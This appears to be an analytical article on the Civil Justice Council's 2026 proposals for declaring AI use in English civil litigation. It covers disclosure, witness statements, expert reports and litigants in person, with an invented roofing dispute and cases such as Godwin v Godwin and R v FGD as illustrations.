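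Regulators also discipline lawyers, and the penalties can be severe. A registered foreign lawyer (one who qualified abroad and is registered with the SRA) used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations to fight a case before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal. The tribunal ended the lawyer's right to practise in that capacity, according to Rose (2026), in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*.

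### AI in disclosure

Lawyers also use AI to decide which of a client's existing documents the other side will see. Newer tools go beyond the technology-assisted review that the High Court approved in 2016 because they can search by context and follow detailed written prompts. For example, the warehouse owner's solicitor might instruct a program to find every email that mentions damp before the roofers started work. After lawyers test the prompt on a sample and refine it, the program can go through the remaining documents without a person reading them.

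The interim report acknowledged that this kind of search involves much less human oversight. Its mistakes are also harder for an opponent to discover than a false citation. The roofers' barrister can look up a case and find that it does not exist, but has no easy way to notice an email that the owner's software missed. That is a reason to tell the other side how the search worked, and perhaps to share the prompts and test samples.

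Even so, the working group saw no urgent need for a statement about AI in disclosure lists. In October it recommended that any guidance wait for the review of PD 57AD, the disclosure rules for the Business and Property Courts.

Waiting makes sense, since guidance written now could contradict the revised rules within months. If the group reviewing PD 57AD deals with prompts and samples, the AI practice direction may need little more than a cross-reference. Until then, parties will have to agree on how to use these tools or ask a judge to decide, and the judge will consider how widely and how well the party searched, as in 2016.

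## Statements by witnesses of fact

Solicitors draft most witness statements and pleadings, but a witness statement should be in the witness's own words. In a civil trial, the statement replaces the questions that the witness's own side would otherwise ask in court. The judge reads it, and the other side usually starts cross-examining the witness almost immediately. If software has reshaped the statement, the judge may hear the witness's own version only under cross-examination.

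Paragraph 18 of PD 32, which applies generally in the civil courts, requires a statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. The Civil Justice Council's interim report accepted that lawyers comply with this requirement when they write down what a witness tells them. Outside the Business and Property Courts, the lawyer does not sign anything about how they prepared the statement.

The stricter PD 57AC applies to trials in the Business and Property Courts, even when a party has no lawyer. Under its guidance, lawyers should avoid leading questions, which suggest the answer. A briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*, adds that witnesses must confirm they understand their duty to the court. A lawyer who helped with the statement must certify that it complies.

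None of these provisions mentions AI. The working group's proposals allowed AI transcription. The group recorded a suggestion that PD 57AC prevents a solicitor from using AI even to help transcribe an interview, but did not adopt it.

### What AI redrafting does to evidence

A chatbot that tidies a witness's draft tends to produce fluent, confident prose. This is useful in a letter but harmful in a witness statement, where hesitations are informative. A judge who reads "I think it was the Tuesday, because the skip came that day" learns how sure the witness is, and why. The judge loses that information if a tool changes the sentence to "On Tuesday 4 March".

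The witness may also come to remember the new version. *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), an article in the Australian legal magazine Proctor, cites an experiment by Samantha Chan and colleagues in which conversational AI amplified false memories in witness interviews. The researchers included misleading questions, so the result does not show that asking a chatbot to fix the grammar changes anyone's memory. The result is more worrying for a witness who lets a chatbot interview them as an easy way to get a first draft. Proctor advised solicitors who tidy a statement with a chatbot to keep the original, in case they later need to show that the tool invented nothing.

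The Bar Council raised similar concerns in a consultation response quoted by the law firm CMS. It pointed out that many AI tools enhance or suggest text, so a statement might depart from the witness's own words or contain conclusions the witness would not have reached alone. Both the Bar Council and the Law Society supported a declaration. The Law Society also wanted urgent guidance before any rule change. It suggested that the guidance could tell people not to produce witness statements with AI, and define what "producing" a statement with AI means.

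### How the declaration changed

The table compares the February proposal with the October recommendation, as Legal Futures, Local Government Lawyer and Carolino described it.

| | Interim report, February 2026 | Final report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the declaration | The lawyer involved in preparing the statement | The witness of fact |
| Which statements need it | Trial statements prepared with a lawyer's help | Statements by witnesses of fact; the accounts mention no limit to trials |
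| What the signatory declares | Nobody used AI for the purposes of generating the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence | No AI tool "generated or influenced" the substantive content |
| Statements that lawyers make themselves | No declaration on statements for use before trial, if they name the responsible lawyer | No declaration, unless the lawyer is giving evidence as a witness of fact |
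| Machine translation | Allow it if the party names the tool and opponents can check the result | The accounts do not mention it |

The most important change is that witnesses, rather than lawyers, would sign the declaration. The press accounts do not give the group's reasons for this. The Bar Council's response had already described the proposal as a declaration by witnesses, although the February text required it from lawyers.

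A witness is better placed than a solicitor to declare any use of AI, because the solicitor cannot know whether the witness ran the draft through ChatGPT at home the night before signing it. A declaration by the witness would also cover statements prepared without a lawyer, which the February proposal left out.

But the change also removes a safeguard. The February version would have required the solicitor to make a personal declaration, with their professional reputation at stake. Under the October version, a solicitor in an ordinary County Court case could draft a statement with AI without signing anything. The witness would then make a declaration that only the solicitor knew to be false. Knowingly allowing this would breach the solicitor's duty not to mislead the court, but a careless solicitor might not think about it. The risk is smaller in the Business and Property Courts, where the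 lawyer must still certify that the statement complies with PD 57AC.

In both versions, the witness denies certain uses of AI, so one who used it only to check spelling would sign the same words as one who had never used it. Carolino reported the group's clarification that the declaration would not prevent anyone from using a particular tool. Some firms have been stricter. In April, Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026) said that witness statements "must remain free from any AI input". Neither version requires this, although a cautious solicitor might well advise it.

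### Which statements would need a declaration

In February the group treated a statement for use before trial much like a pleading. If the statement named the lawyer responsible for preparing it, or perhaps only the firm, nobody would have to disclose the use of AI. The Civil Justice Council also consulted on a narrower alternative, which would exempt only certain uses from disclosure, such as checking grammar or summarising the history of the case.

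In October the distinction seems to have shifted to types of witness. Legal Futures reported that statements lawyers prepare and sign themselves would be exempt, unless the lawyers were giving evidence as witnesses of fact. Read literally, that report means the declaration would apply if the warehouse owner made a statement asking for an urgent order to stop the roofers from removing materials. But in the summer Legal Futures had described the group's continuing work as covering statements for trial. The October accounts may have left out a limit that the group kept.

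A good argument for including these earlier statements is that judges usually decide pre-trial applications without cross-examination, so nobody questions the witness about the wording. But solicitors often have to prepare such statements in a few hours, and much of the content is procedural background that AI can summarise without distorting anyone's memory.

The exemption for lawyers suits a solicitor who summarises the history of a case to support a request for more time. It is less clear whether the exemption should cover a solicitor who has to explain why they missed a deadline, because they are then describing their own actions and look very much like a witness of fact. A solicitor who attended the meeting where the roofers agreed their price, and gives evidence about it, would plainly be a witness of fact.

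Small claims raise a separate problem. In May 2026 Garfield, the AI law firm, won at trial for a freelancer claiming unpaid fees. According to CMS, a barrister argued the case, but Garfield did the background work, including preparing witness statements. If software writes the substance of a witness statement, the witness cannot truthfully sign the declaration. In February the group proposed putting the declaration in Part 32 of the CPR. Most of Part 32 does not apply to small claims, so a declaration there would probably not affect Garfield's clients, but one in a free-standing practice direction might.

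### Statements in other languages

A witness who speaks little English can make a statement in another language. The party must then provide a translation, and the translator must certify that it is accurate. The Civil Justice Council asked in February whether the rules should deal with human translators who use AI. The working group seemed to think the court might not need to ask how a translator had produced a translation if they were willing to certify its accuracy.

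The group also asked whether parties should be able to use publicly available machine translation. It suggested allowing this if the party named the tool and the other side could use the same tool to check the translation. It considered letting only lawyers do so, but thought this "unduly restrictive" because it did not want to discourage people without lawyers, who may be unable to pay for a translator. The suggested check is weak, since the same tool may well repeat its mistake. It would be better to check with a different tool, and better still to ask someone who reads the language.

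Under the October wording, it matters whether the declaration applies to the original statement or to its English translation. Machine translation generates every word of the English text, so the witness can sign the declaration only if it applies to the original. That reading makes more sense, because the original is the witness's own account and remains available for comparison. It would not help a witness who dictates in Polish, has a chatbot turn the recording into English and signs only the English. That witness should sign a Polish statement and provide the English as a translation.

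### From a voice recording to a signed statement

Suppose the warehouse owner's main witness is a night supervisor who found the leak. The trial will be in an ordinary County Court, so PD 57AC does not apply.

The supervisor records a voice memo the next morning: "I got in about ten, I think, and it was dripping on the pallets by bay fifteen." Nobody has used AI yet, so nothing prevents the supervisor from signing the declaration later.

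The phone then transcribes the memo and writes "bay fifty". Transcription is an administrative use, and the supervisor could still sign as long as somebody corrects the mistake. If "bay fifty" reaches the final statement, software has changed the evidence and the declaration would be wrong.

Next, the solicitor interviews the supervisor by video, asks open questions and has software produce a full transcript. The supervisor could still sign the declaration. The solicitor then pastes the transcript into a drafting tool, which produces a statement beginning "At approximately 10pm I observed significant water ingress affecting stored goods." The supervisor could not sign the declaration for this version, because AI wrote it, and the words "I think" are gone. Checking every fact would not help, because the declaration covers where the content came from as well as whether it is true.

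The solicitor can fix this by going back to the transcript and drafting the statement without AI. If the new draft keeps the order of events from the AI version, the position is less certain, because choosing what to include and what to put first can influence content. If the solicitor ignores the AI version completely, uses the supervisor's own phrases and lets a spell-checker correct "palets", the supervisor could sign.

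The supervisor takes this draft home and asks a chatbot whether anything is missing. It suggests mentioning the weather. The supervisor remembers heavy rain and adds a sentence about it. The memory is genuine and the words are the supervisor's own, but the chatbot prompted the sentence. On an ordinary reading of "influenced", the supervisor could not sign while that sentence stays in. There would have been no difficulty if the solicitor had asked about the weather instead. The lawyers in Law360's report were worried about this kind of routine preparation.

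Uploading the draft could also waive legal privilege, the right not to show the other side communications with one's lawyers. According to CMS, an immigration tribunal decided this year that putting confidential documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT has this effect. If the supervisor uploads the draft to ask about the weather, the roofers could therefore argue that they are entitled to see it.

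Before the supervisor signs, the solicitor should explain how the firm used AI and ask what the supervisor did at home. Reed Smith advises lawyers to agree at the start of a case which tools witnesses may use. In this example, agreeing this early would have been much easier than deciding later whether the sentence about rain could stay.

### Godwin v Godwin

In Godwin v Godwin, a High Court case from April 2026, a witness used AI and could not prove how. The case involved two brothers who disagreed about how to lay their father's body to rest. Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI to assist with witness statements* notes that neither had a lawyer. The court had ordered the parties to follow PD 57AC.

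The defendant and his former wife each acknowledged in their witness statements that they had received limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation from a "digital assistant", which was ChatGPT. Both said that they had written their own first drafts and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words. The court could not check this because it did not have the drafts.

According to CMS, Judge Klein saw "no good reason" for either of them to use ChatGPT, since they could have used the spelling and grammar checker in Word. The judge also found "digital assistant" an unusual way to refer to an AI tool, and could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied the phrase. Klein could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words, so the judge treated their evidence with caution but did not reject it outright.

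Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* asked whether having lawyers might have changed the outcome for the parties. A competent solicitor would at least have told them to keep the drafts.

If the two witnesses' account was true, both could have signed the October declaration, because correcting spelling is an administrative use. The judge would still have had no drafts to compare. The judge might even have known less, since the witnesses volunteered that they had used a tool and the declaration would not have required them to say so. The declaration's advantage is that they would have had to consider, before signing, whether ChatGPT had affected the content.

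### Coaching by AI

Canadian Lawyer's *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* confirms that the rape trial a judge halted at Lewes Crown Court is the same case as the Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026). The AI use came to light by accident, after the complainant produced screenshots during cross-examination to answer a challenge about their whereabouts on the night in question. This led to an examination of the complainant's phone, which contained an AI summary of their recollections and a mock cross-examination with suggested answers. Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach* quotes the tool's explanation that the exercise would let the complainant "see how strong and consistent [their] account actually is".

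Lawyers may familiarise witnesses with court procedure, but nobody may rehearse their answers with them. Reed Smith traces this distinction to R v Momodou (2005). In FGD the Court of Appeal decided that the rule against coaching also covers coaching by AI, and said all witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare to give evidence.

The court nevertheless thought that the trial could be fair. The complainant had recorded their main evidence in an interview soon after going to the police and long before using AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. Human coaching usually happens in private, but here the jury could see all the AI material, Legal Futures reported. The jury also had text messages from the time of the events, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI*.

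The rules on coaching are the same in civil trials, as Simmons & Simmons points out, but a civil witness's main evidence is normally the written statement. Solicitors may take that statement months or years after the events, by which time the witness may have discussed them with a chatbot. Unless somebody made an early recording, like the supervisor's voice memo, the court has no account from before that discussion to compare with the statement. AI coaching could therefore be more damaging in a civil case than it was in FGD.

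The proposed declaration would deal with only part of this problem, because it concerns how the witness prepared the statement. A witness could sign it truthfully and later rehearse answers with a chatbot. The declaration would also have made no difference in UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta, a High Court case in which one of the claimants received live coaching through smart glasses during cross-examination. Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026) reported that the court rejected all of that claimant's evidence, including the written statement.

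### Objections to the declaration

The obvious objection is that nobody can verify the declaration. A family court judge reportedly had this difficulty in M v F, where a witness had prepared a statement with help from AI. According to julia507's blog post *AI in the family courts*, lengthy questioning about the tool still left the judge unclear about how the witness had used it. The account is second-hand, and the full judgment had not appeared when julia507 wrote. But it is plausible, because people often cannot remember which words a chatbot suggested.

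A statement of truth is hard to verify too, but courts still find it useful. Signing one reminds witnesses that the document is serious, and those who sign without an honest belief in the facts risk contempt proceedings. An AI declaration could work in a similar way, and it would give the other side's barrister an obvious subject for questions. It would probably help most with honest witnesses who did not know that rephrasing was a problem, since dishonest witnesses would sign anyway.

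A requirement to keep drafts and recordings would be a better response to the problem in Godwin. In February the working group raised a concern about interview records that would support such a requirement, but press accounts of the final report do not mention one. Keeping a first draft takes almost no effort, and it would have given the judge in Godwin something to check.

The declaration could also be hard on some witnesses with disabilities. The working group classed accessibility software as an administrative use, so a witness with poor eyesight could have a program read the draft aloud, and one who cannot type could dictate. The declaration would be harder for a witness who has difficulty forming sentences because of a condition and relies on AI to complete them, because that software generates content even if it expresses exactly what the witness means.

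PD 32 requires a witness's own words only "if practicable", which allows for such cases. The October declaration, as the press reported it, has no similar qualification. This witness could ask a judge to approve a different form of words, but that takes time and money. The CPRC could avoid the problem by writing an exception into the declaration. A witness with limited English could instead use the translation rules, provided somebody can pay for a translator or the CPRC accepts machine translation.

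The declaration also raises a question of consistency, because it would not cover how lawyers themselves shape evidence. A solicitor who changes "it was dripping" to "there was significant water ingress" does the same damage as a chatbot that made the same change, yet the witness could still sign the AI declaration. In the Business and Property Courts, PD 57AC partly addresses this by limiting solicitors' drafting.

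Outside the Business and Property Courts, only the general requirement in PD 32 applies, with no certificate. The working group considered that extending the whole PD 57AC regime to other courts was beyond its terms of reference. In February it proposed that lawyers in those courts should sign for their use of AI, but the October version seems to have dropped that proposal. The CPRC could restore it by requiring the solicitor to sign alongside the witness, which would also protect witnesses who do not know what software the solicitor used.

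## Expert reports

Under the Civil Justice Council's proposal, an expert could use AI for the substance of a report as long as the expert explained what the AI had contributed. Although the foreman in the roofers' claim could not let a chatbot rewrite any recollection, the surveyor could ask one to search the technical literature on roofing membranes and rely on what it found.

A foreman's memory of a roof being installed matters because nobody else has it, and nobody can recover it once software has altered it. The opinion of a surveyor who was not there is useful because it applies professional knowledge to material both sides can see. A second surveyor can examine the same roof membrane and check whether the conclusion follows. Experts have also always relied on other people's work, such as laboratory tests and published studies. The Civil Justice Council's interim report accepted that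 expert evidence "may properly include AI generated material" if the expert identifies and explains it.

### The duties experts already have

Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, an expert's overriding duty is to help the court on matters within their expertise. A warehouse owner's surveyor, for example, must therefore report a badly fitted gutter even if the owner's builder fitted it.

PD 35 requires experts to be independent and objective, and to list the literature they relied on. Where professional opinion varies, they must summarise the range of views and give reasons for their own. If somebody else carried out a test or measurement, the expert must identify that person, give their qualifications and state whether the expert supervised the work.

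Paragraph 3.3 of PD 35 sets the wording of the expert's statement of truth. The expert confirms that the report makes clear which facts are within their own knowledge, that those facts are true, and that the opinions are their "true and complete professional opinions".

None of this wording deals with AI, though the requirement about tests comes closest. If an assistant measured the damp under the roof, the surveyor has to disclose it, and it would be odd if the surveyor did not also have to disclose software that interpreted the readings. But the surveyor must also give the qualifications of the person who did the test, which makes the requirement hard to apply to software.

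The other side can put written questions to an expert, and judges often order opposing experts to discuss the case and list their disagreements. Cross-examination comes last, at the trial, which experts rarely attend in smaller claims. If the report doesn't mention that the expert used AI, the subject may never come up.

### How experts have used AI

Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses, received responses from 525 experts to its 2025 survey. The interim report noted that 20% of them had used AI in their expert witness work. According to *AI*, a briefing on expert witnesses by the law firm Kennedys, that was up from 9.31%, and 89% wanted guidance. The survey is more than a year old, so use has probably grown. The 20% may also include people who only used AI to transcribe dictation and so would have nothing to declare under the October proposal.

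One expert said in the survey that a solicitor had insisted on supplying a draft report written by AI. Mr Justice Waksman told Bond Solon's conference in November 2025 that this was "a gross breach of duty on the part of the solicitor", the Law Gazette reported. He was also troubled that 14% of experts were willing to accept instructions on that basis. Declaring the use of AI would not make such a report acceptable, because even an expert who checked the draft and agreed with it would have started from an answer that one side had supplied.

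The best-known failure is *Kohls v Ellison*, which a federal court in Minnesota decided in January 2025. An expert on the dangers of AI and misinformation had used generative AI to draft written evidence, which cited two academic articles that do not exist. Judge Laura Provinzino wrote that the expert had "fallen victim to the siren call of relying too heavily on AI" (quoted in Bond Solon's *Experts would be wise to heed a recent warning to lawyers*, 2025). The court excluded the evidence. Mosby (2026), in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, warned experts not to assume that they can spot errors "by eye" just because they know the subject, and the expert in *Kohls* missed the false citations despite specialising in the dangers of AI.

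In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York trust dispute, another American expert used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check calculations. The expert, whose field was fiduciary services (looking after other people's money), could not remember the prompt or explain how Copilot had reached its answer. The judge then put a similar question to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different figures. Mosby presented the case as a warning in *How not to use AI in expert evidence*.

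The closest English example is *Cornwall Council v M and others* (2026). An independent social worker, instructed as an expert, used Copilot in producing a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives or friends who might care for a child, and a further report. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's report and that the evidence could not carry much weight.

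This was a family case, outside the CPR, so the proposed declaration would not have applied to it, but it illustrates the declaration's purpose better than *Kohls* does. Anyone can discover that an academic article does not exist by looking it up, but there is no such check on whether a parent copes well under pressure, because the answer depends on the judgement of the professional who met the parent. If the reader cannot tell which judgements came from the social worker and which from Copilot, all of them lose value.

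The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) pointed out that when local authority social workers use AI to record and transcribe meetings, nobody keeps the original audio. An expert who relies on the resulting notes cannot check them against what people said.

### The recommended declaration

According to Local Government Lawyer, the final report recommends that experts make a declaration in any report whose substance AI has generated or influenced. They would have to give enough detail "to enable the expert's evidence to be scrutinised and tested effectively", as quoted by Legal Futures.

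Carolino reported two reasons for the recommendation: transparency and a level playing field between experts. Suppose the owner's surveyor uses AI to go through ten years of maintenance records, while the roofers' surveyor reads a sample by hand. If the owner's surveyor reports that nobody ever complained about the old roof, the roofers' surveyor cannot respond to that claim without knowing what the software searched for and whether anyone checked the results.

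In February the working group proposed that experts should explain every use of AI that was not administrative. The requirement in the October version depends on whether AI affected the report. For example, a surveyor might ask a chatbot to summarise a long technical standard, find the summary useless and read the standard instead. The February version would have required the surveyor to explain this, but the October version would not.

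According to press reports, the October recommendation also drops the February requirement to name the tool in every case. The name hardly matters for a literature search, since the other side can read the papers. It matters much more for a calculation like the one in *Weber*, which the opposing expert cannot repeat without knowing which program produced it.

In February the group consulted on adding a confirmation about AI to the statement of truth, which every expert signs. The October declaration, as Local Government Lawyer described it, is needed only where AI has affected the report. This change may be accidental, but a judge who saw no declaration could not tell whether the expert had considered the question or forgotten about it. The CPRC could solve this by having every expert confirm either that AI did not affect the substance of the report or that the report explains how it did.

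The accounts also differ on how much AI influence would trigger the declaration. According to So, the rule would cover reports in which AI had produced or informed "a significant chunk" of the content, but the other accounts mention no such threshold. Without one, "influenced" is as unclear for experts as for witnesses of fact.

In earlier remarks quoted by Local Government Lawyer, Sir Colin Birss compared AI searches to a word search, which nobody would "laboriously explain". He suggested that someone who claims the documents found are the only important ones in a collection should disclose the search method, because it is then relevant. Under this sensible approach, a surveyor who used AI to find a paper and then read it would not need to explain the search. They would need to explain it if they wrote that no published test had ever found this membrane to fail, because the reliability of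 that statement depends on the search.

### Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's speech

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the working group, discussed several of these points at Bond Solon's conference in Westminster in early November 2026, shortly after the final report came out. She was then interim deputy president of the High Court's Business and Property Division. So's account relies on the Law Society Gazette's report of the speech.

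Smith encouraged experts to start disclosing their use of AI without waiting for a rule. Those who did not properly indicate uses that might "directly or even indirectly generate or influence" their evidence could face searching questions in cross-examination. Because it includes indirect influence, Smith's advice is broader than the recommendation as the press reported it. The conference speech is not binding, but experts who appear in the Business and Property Courts would be unwise to ignore it.

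The judge also advised experts to confirm, when they receive instructions, whether they can use AI at all, since intellectual property, data protection or regulatory requirements may prevent it. They should discuss any intended use with the solicitor, even if the instructions do not mention AI. This would also protect the solicitor, who might otherwise learn about the use of AI from the other side's barrister.

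Smith said the group envisaged that the declaration might cover the method used, confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose and, "exceptionally although not always", name the tool. To confirm that a tool was appropriate, an expert has to know something about how often it makes mistakes on that kind of task. Smith listed inadequate training and a poor understanding of what AI can do among the practical risks.

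The judge, Smith, described the key risk as "the erosion of independent judgment" and warned experts against outsourcing their opinions to an AI agent. An expert's judgment could erode even if the report contained no errors. Suppose a chatbot suggests that a roof leaks because the roofers used too little adhesive. The surveyor then inspects the roof, finds thin adhesive in two places and agrees. The conclusion may be right, but the surveyor was checking the chatbot's suggestion rather than forming an independent opinion, and may have paid less attention to the gutter.

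A declaration can reveal this but cannot prevent it. If the surveyor has to explain what the chatbot contributed, the other side can ask what the surveyor thought before using it. A surveyor who expects that question has a good reason to write down a first opinion before using the chatbot.

### What an adequate declaration might look like

The following text is an illustration for the invented roofing case. It is not wording from the council.

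> I used a generative AI system for two tasks that affected this report. First, I asked it to sort my 212 inspection photographs by type of defect. I then looked at every photograph myself and corrected the classification of nine, and the totals in section 4 reflect those corrections. Second, I asked it to find published tests of this adhesive. It suggested six papers, one of which did not exist. I read the other five and rely on three in section 6. The system was suitable for these tasks because I could check each result against the photograph or the paper. I recorded my opinion on the cause of the leak in my site notes of 12 May, before I used the system. I have kept my prompts and its answers.

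The surveyor does not name the system, because the other side can test both results without it by sorting the photographs again and reading the papers. The other side might still ask about the two papers the surveyor read but did not use. PD 35 would require the surveyor to deal with those papers if they supported a different opinion.

A sentence such as "AI assisted in the preparation of this report, and I have reviewed its output" would give the other side almost no information, because it does not identify which parts AI affected or how the expert checked them. If the CPRC leaves "sufficient information" undefined, many experts will probably use a sentence like this, and solicitors will put it in their templates.

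Some uses would need more explanation. If the surveyor had used AI to model how water moved through the roof, the other side's expert would need the name and version of the program, the measurements entered and the assumptions behind the model. An expert who cannot supply these details is in the same position as the expert in *Weber*.

### The 2014 guidance

The council published its Guidance for the Instruction of Experts in Civil Claims in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT appeared. It covers matters such as how solicitors should appoint experts and what a report should contain. Under PD 35, experts and the people who instruct them should take account of it.

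The Expert Witness Institute (EWI), a membership body for experts, reported that the final report recommends adding good practice guidelines on AI to this document. According to So, the council wanted the declaration to go into the guidance, but EWI and Carolino treated the declaration and the guidelines as separate recommendations. The difference matters because a rule would oblige experts to make the declaration, while guidance would only encourage them to.

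Most of what Smith told the conference would fit better in the guidance than in a rule. A rule can require an expert to disclose an AI-generated calculation, but it is poorly suited to explaining how to check one. The guidance could ask solicitors to cover AI in the letter of instruction, so that they and the expert agree on acceptable tools before work begins. It could also tell experts to keep their prompts and solicitors not to send experts a draft written by AI.

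### Experts' concerns

EWI asked its members for their views before it responded to the February consultation. In *Civil Justice Council Consultation on Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, Mosby asked whether guidance for experts should be left to their professional bodies, and how experts should deal with inconsistencies between those bodies. A surveyor who is also a chartered engineer could face two sets of rules on AI. The duty to the court would prevail in a direct conflict, but most differences would be smaller, such as how long to keep records. Common guidelines in the 2014 document would give every expert in a civil claim the same starting point.

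EWI also passed on the council's question whether a declaration should always identify the AI tool and, if so, "to what end". Some experts would have a practical reason to object, for example if their firm had built its own system and wanted to keep it from competitors. Smith's remarks suggest that they could usually leave out the tool's name. They would still have to explain the method, and an expert who refused would have little ground for complaint if the judge gave the evidence less weight.

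A more serious concern is that the rule could penalise candour. An expert who declares using AI can be cross-examined about each use, while one who used it more heavily and did not declare it may face no questions about it. Nobody can reliably detect AI use from the text of a report, so the declaration depends largely on experts' honesty. But the rest of PD 35 does too, and experts have more to lose than most witnesses because many give evidence regularly, and opposing lawyers can cite a judge's published criticism in every later case.

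Judges could reduce the problem by how they treat the first declarations they see. If they give less weight to every report that mentions AI, experts will learn to mention it as rarely as they can. The judge in *Cornwall* gave the evidence less weight because AI had influenced a significant part of the report. That reason would not apply to a surveyor who had used AI to sort photographs and then checked them all.

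## People who bring or defend a case without a lawyer

Suppose the warehouse owner runs out of money for a solicitor and has to defend the roofers' claim alone, as a litigant in person. The owner asks a chatbot to draft the defence, a witness statement and a skeleton argument. If the skeleton argument cites an invented case, the judge cannot refer the owner to a professional regulator, because the owner does not have one.

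The Civil Justice Council's approach to lawyers' documents depends on a named lawyer taking responsibility for them, so it does not fit this situation. Yet the October recommendations would apparently not require an AI declaration on the owner's defence or skeleton argument either.

### Why the group left them out

The working group's remit originally covered lawyers, and the group had it extended to experts but not to litigants in person. In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council explained that AI use by litigants in person "requires a different focus", because they are not subject to the professional regulation on which its other proposals rely. It suggested that a further report might be worthwhile.

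The group also thought that regulating people without lawyers would be particularly difficult. A chatbot may be the only help they can get, so a rule that discouraged its use could make it harder for them to put their case. But people without legal training can rarely check what a chatbot tells them about the law, and many will file its mistakes without realising the risk. Their duty not to knowingly mislead the court does not cover honest mistakes.

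The group pointed out that litigants in person got the law wrong long before chatbots existed. Judges know they cannot rely on these litigants' legal submissions as they would on a lawyer's, so a false citation from the owner is less likely to deceive a judge than one from a barrister. But somebody still has to look it up, and if the roofers' solicitor does, the roofers pay for the time.

Consultees asked for guidance for litigants in person, according to Legal Futures, and the group responded by recommending that the council and the CPRC consider the matter urgently. Local Government Lawyer described the task as considering such guidance, while Carolino wrote that the CPRC would revise the practice direction as needed in light of the council's recommendations. If Carolino is right, the practice direction could take effect with nothing in it about litigants in person, and the later additions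 could be binding.

### Whether they would have to make the witness declaration

A litigant in person who gives evidence would probably have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the statement, although the press accounts do not make this clear. Legal Futures reported that the requirement covers statements from witnesses of fact and exempts only those that lawyers prepare and sign. The owner who describes the leak is as much a witness of fact as the roofers' foreman. Exempting litigants in person would also be odd, because the foreman would have to sign the declaration while the owner, whose statement a chatbot wrote, would not.

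The CPRC might wait for the council's further work, because the group had no remit to deal with litigants in person and its February proposal covered only trial statements that a lawyer had helped to prepare. But PD 57AC already applies whether or not a party has a lawyer, so it would not be unusual for the declaration to do the same.

The owner would have to understand the distinction between a defence and a witness statement, which few people outside the law know about. A chatbot could write the whole defence, and no AI declaration would be necessary. If the owner then copied three paragraphs of the defence into the witness statement, the declaration in the witness statement would be false. The distinction is less clear at a hearing before trial, where a party can rely on a statement of case, such as a defence, as evidence if it carries a statement of truth. The chatbot's account of the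 leak could therefore reach the judge as evidence without any mention of AI.

An owner who learned about the declaration early enough could dictate an account into a phone and correct the transcript by hand, but one who found out the night before the deadline would be tempted to sign anyway. The CPRC will need to decide what happens when a litigant in person files a statement without the declaration. PD 32 lets judges refuse a statement that does not comply with the formal requirements, but excluding a party's only evidence because the declaration is missing would be harsh. It would usually be fairer to treat the evidence with caution, as the judge did in Godwin v Godwin.

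### What judges do now

Judges already had guidance on this before the working group reported. The current version is the Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), dated 8 October 2025, which replaced an April edition. If a litigant in person seems to have used a chatbot, the judge may ask about this and what checks the litigant made. The judge should also tell them that they are responsible for what they put before the court.

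To do this, a judge has to suspect that a chatbot was involved. The New Law Journal listed the signs given in the April 2025 edition, which include American spelling, unfamiliar or overseas cases, and persuasive writing with obvious substantive errors. Some of these will become less useful, because users can ask for British spelling and better models make fewer obvious errors, but an unfamiliar case is still worth looking up, whoever cites it.

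The approach works best at a hearing, where the judge can talk to the litigant, but most cases never reach one. In the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Annual evidence session with the Lady Chief Justice* (2026), Baroness Carr said that claimants issued 2 million civil claims in 2025 and that about 97% of civil cases settle. So the opponent, rather than a judge, usually has to deal with a chatbot's legal arguments. If the opponent has no lawyer either, perhaps nobody will check those arguments before the parties settle.

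Asking about AI may also help reveal that a litigant lacks mental capacity. Sir Colin Birss has warned that AI could mask a litigant's mental capacity (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). A party who lacks the capacity to conduct a case normally needs another person, called a litigation friend, to conduct it for them. Confused letters and forms can alert a court to a lack of capacity, but a chatbot can make them fluent.

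### How people use AI, and what it costs the courts

Senior judges have been fairly positive about AI-assisted submissions from litigants in person. Baroness Carr told the committee that many judges find them shorter, more helpful and easier to digest. Birss made a similar point in the remarks that Rose reported. He said a real lawyer would be far better than a chatbot, but that many people who use chatbots would never see a lawyer, and that they often explain their cases more clearly and make more relevant points than they would have alone. These are impressions rather than measurements, but judges read these documents every day and have little reason to exaggerate the software's benefits.

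Some litigants in person have used AI successfully. An Oxford doctoral student with no legal training used it to bring a successful claim against the energy supplier SSE, which had tried to charge for a defunct electricity meter (Rose, 2026, *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant*). In November a High Court judge let successful litigants in person recover the £1,488 they had spent on a subscription to an AI legal research tool (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*). A solicitor would charge much more for a contested case, but many people could not risk £1,488 on a claim they might lose.

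The best evidence on what people ask legal AI tools comes from a review by Dr Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University for the Nuffield Foundation. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reported that Sargeant analysed more than 3,800 queries that over 1,000 people put to a legal tool running on GPT-4. Seventy per cent of the queries contained no facts about the person's situation. Two-thirds sought legal information and a third sought advice on what to do.

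A lawyer could not usefully answer a question that gave no facts, and would ask for them. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing facts. The study also does not measure whether the answers helped anyone or how many ended up in court documents. Sargeant reviewed 45 AI tools in administrative, civil and family justice and found little research of that kind. Only seven of the tools had any public evaluation data.

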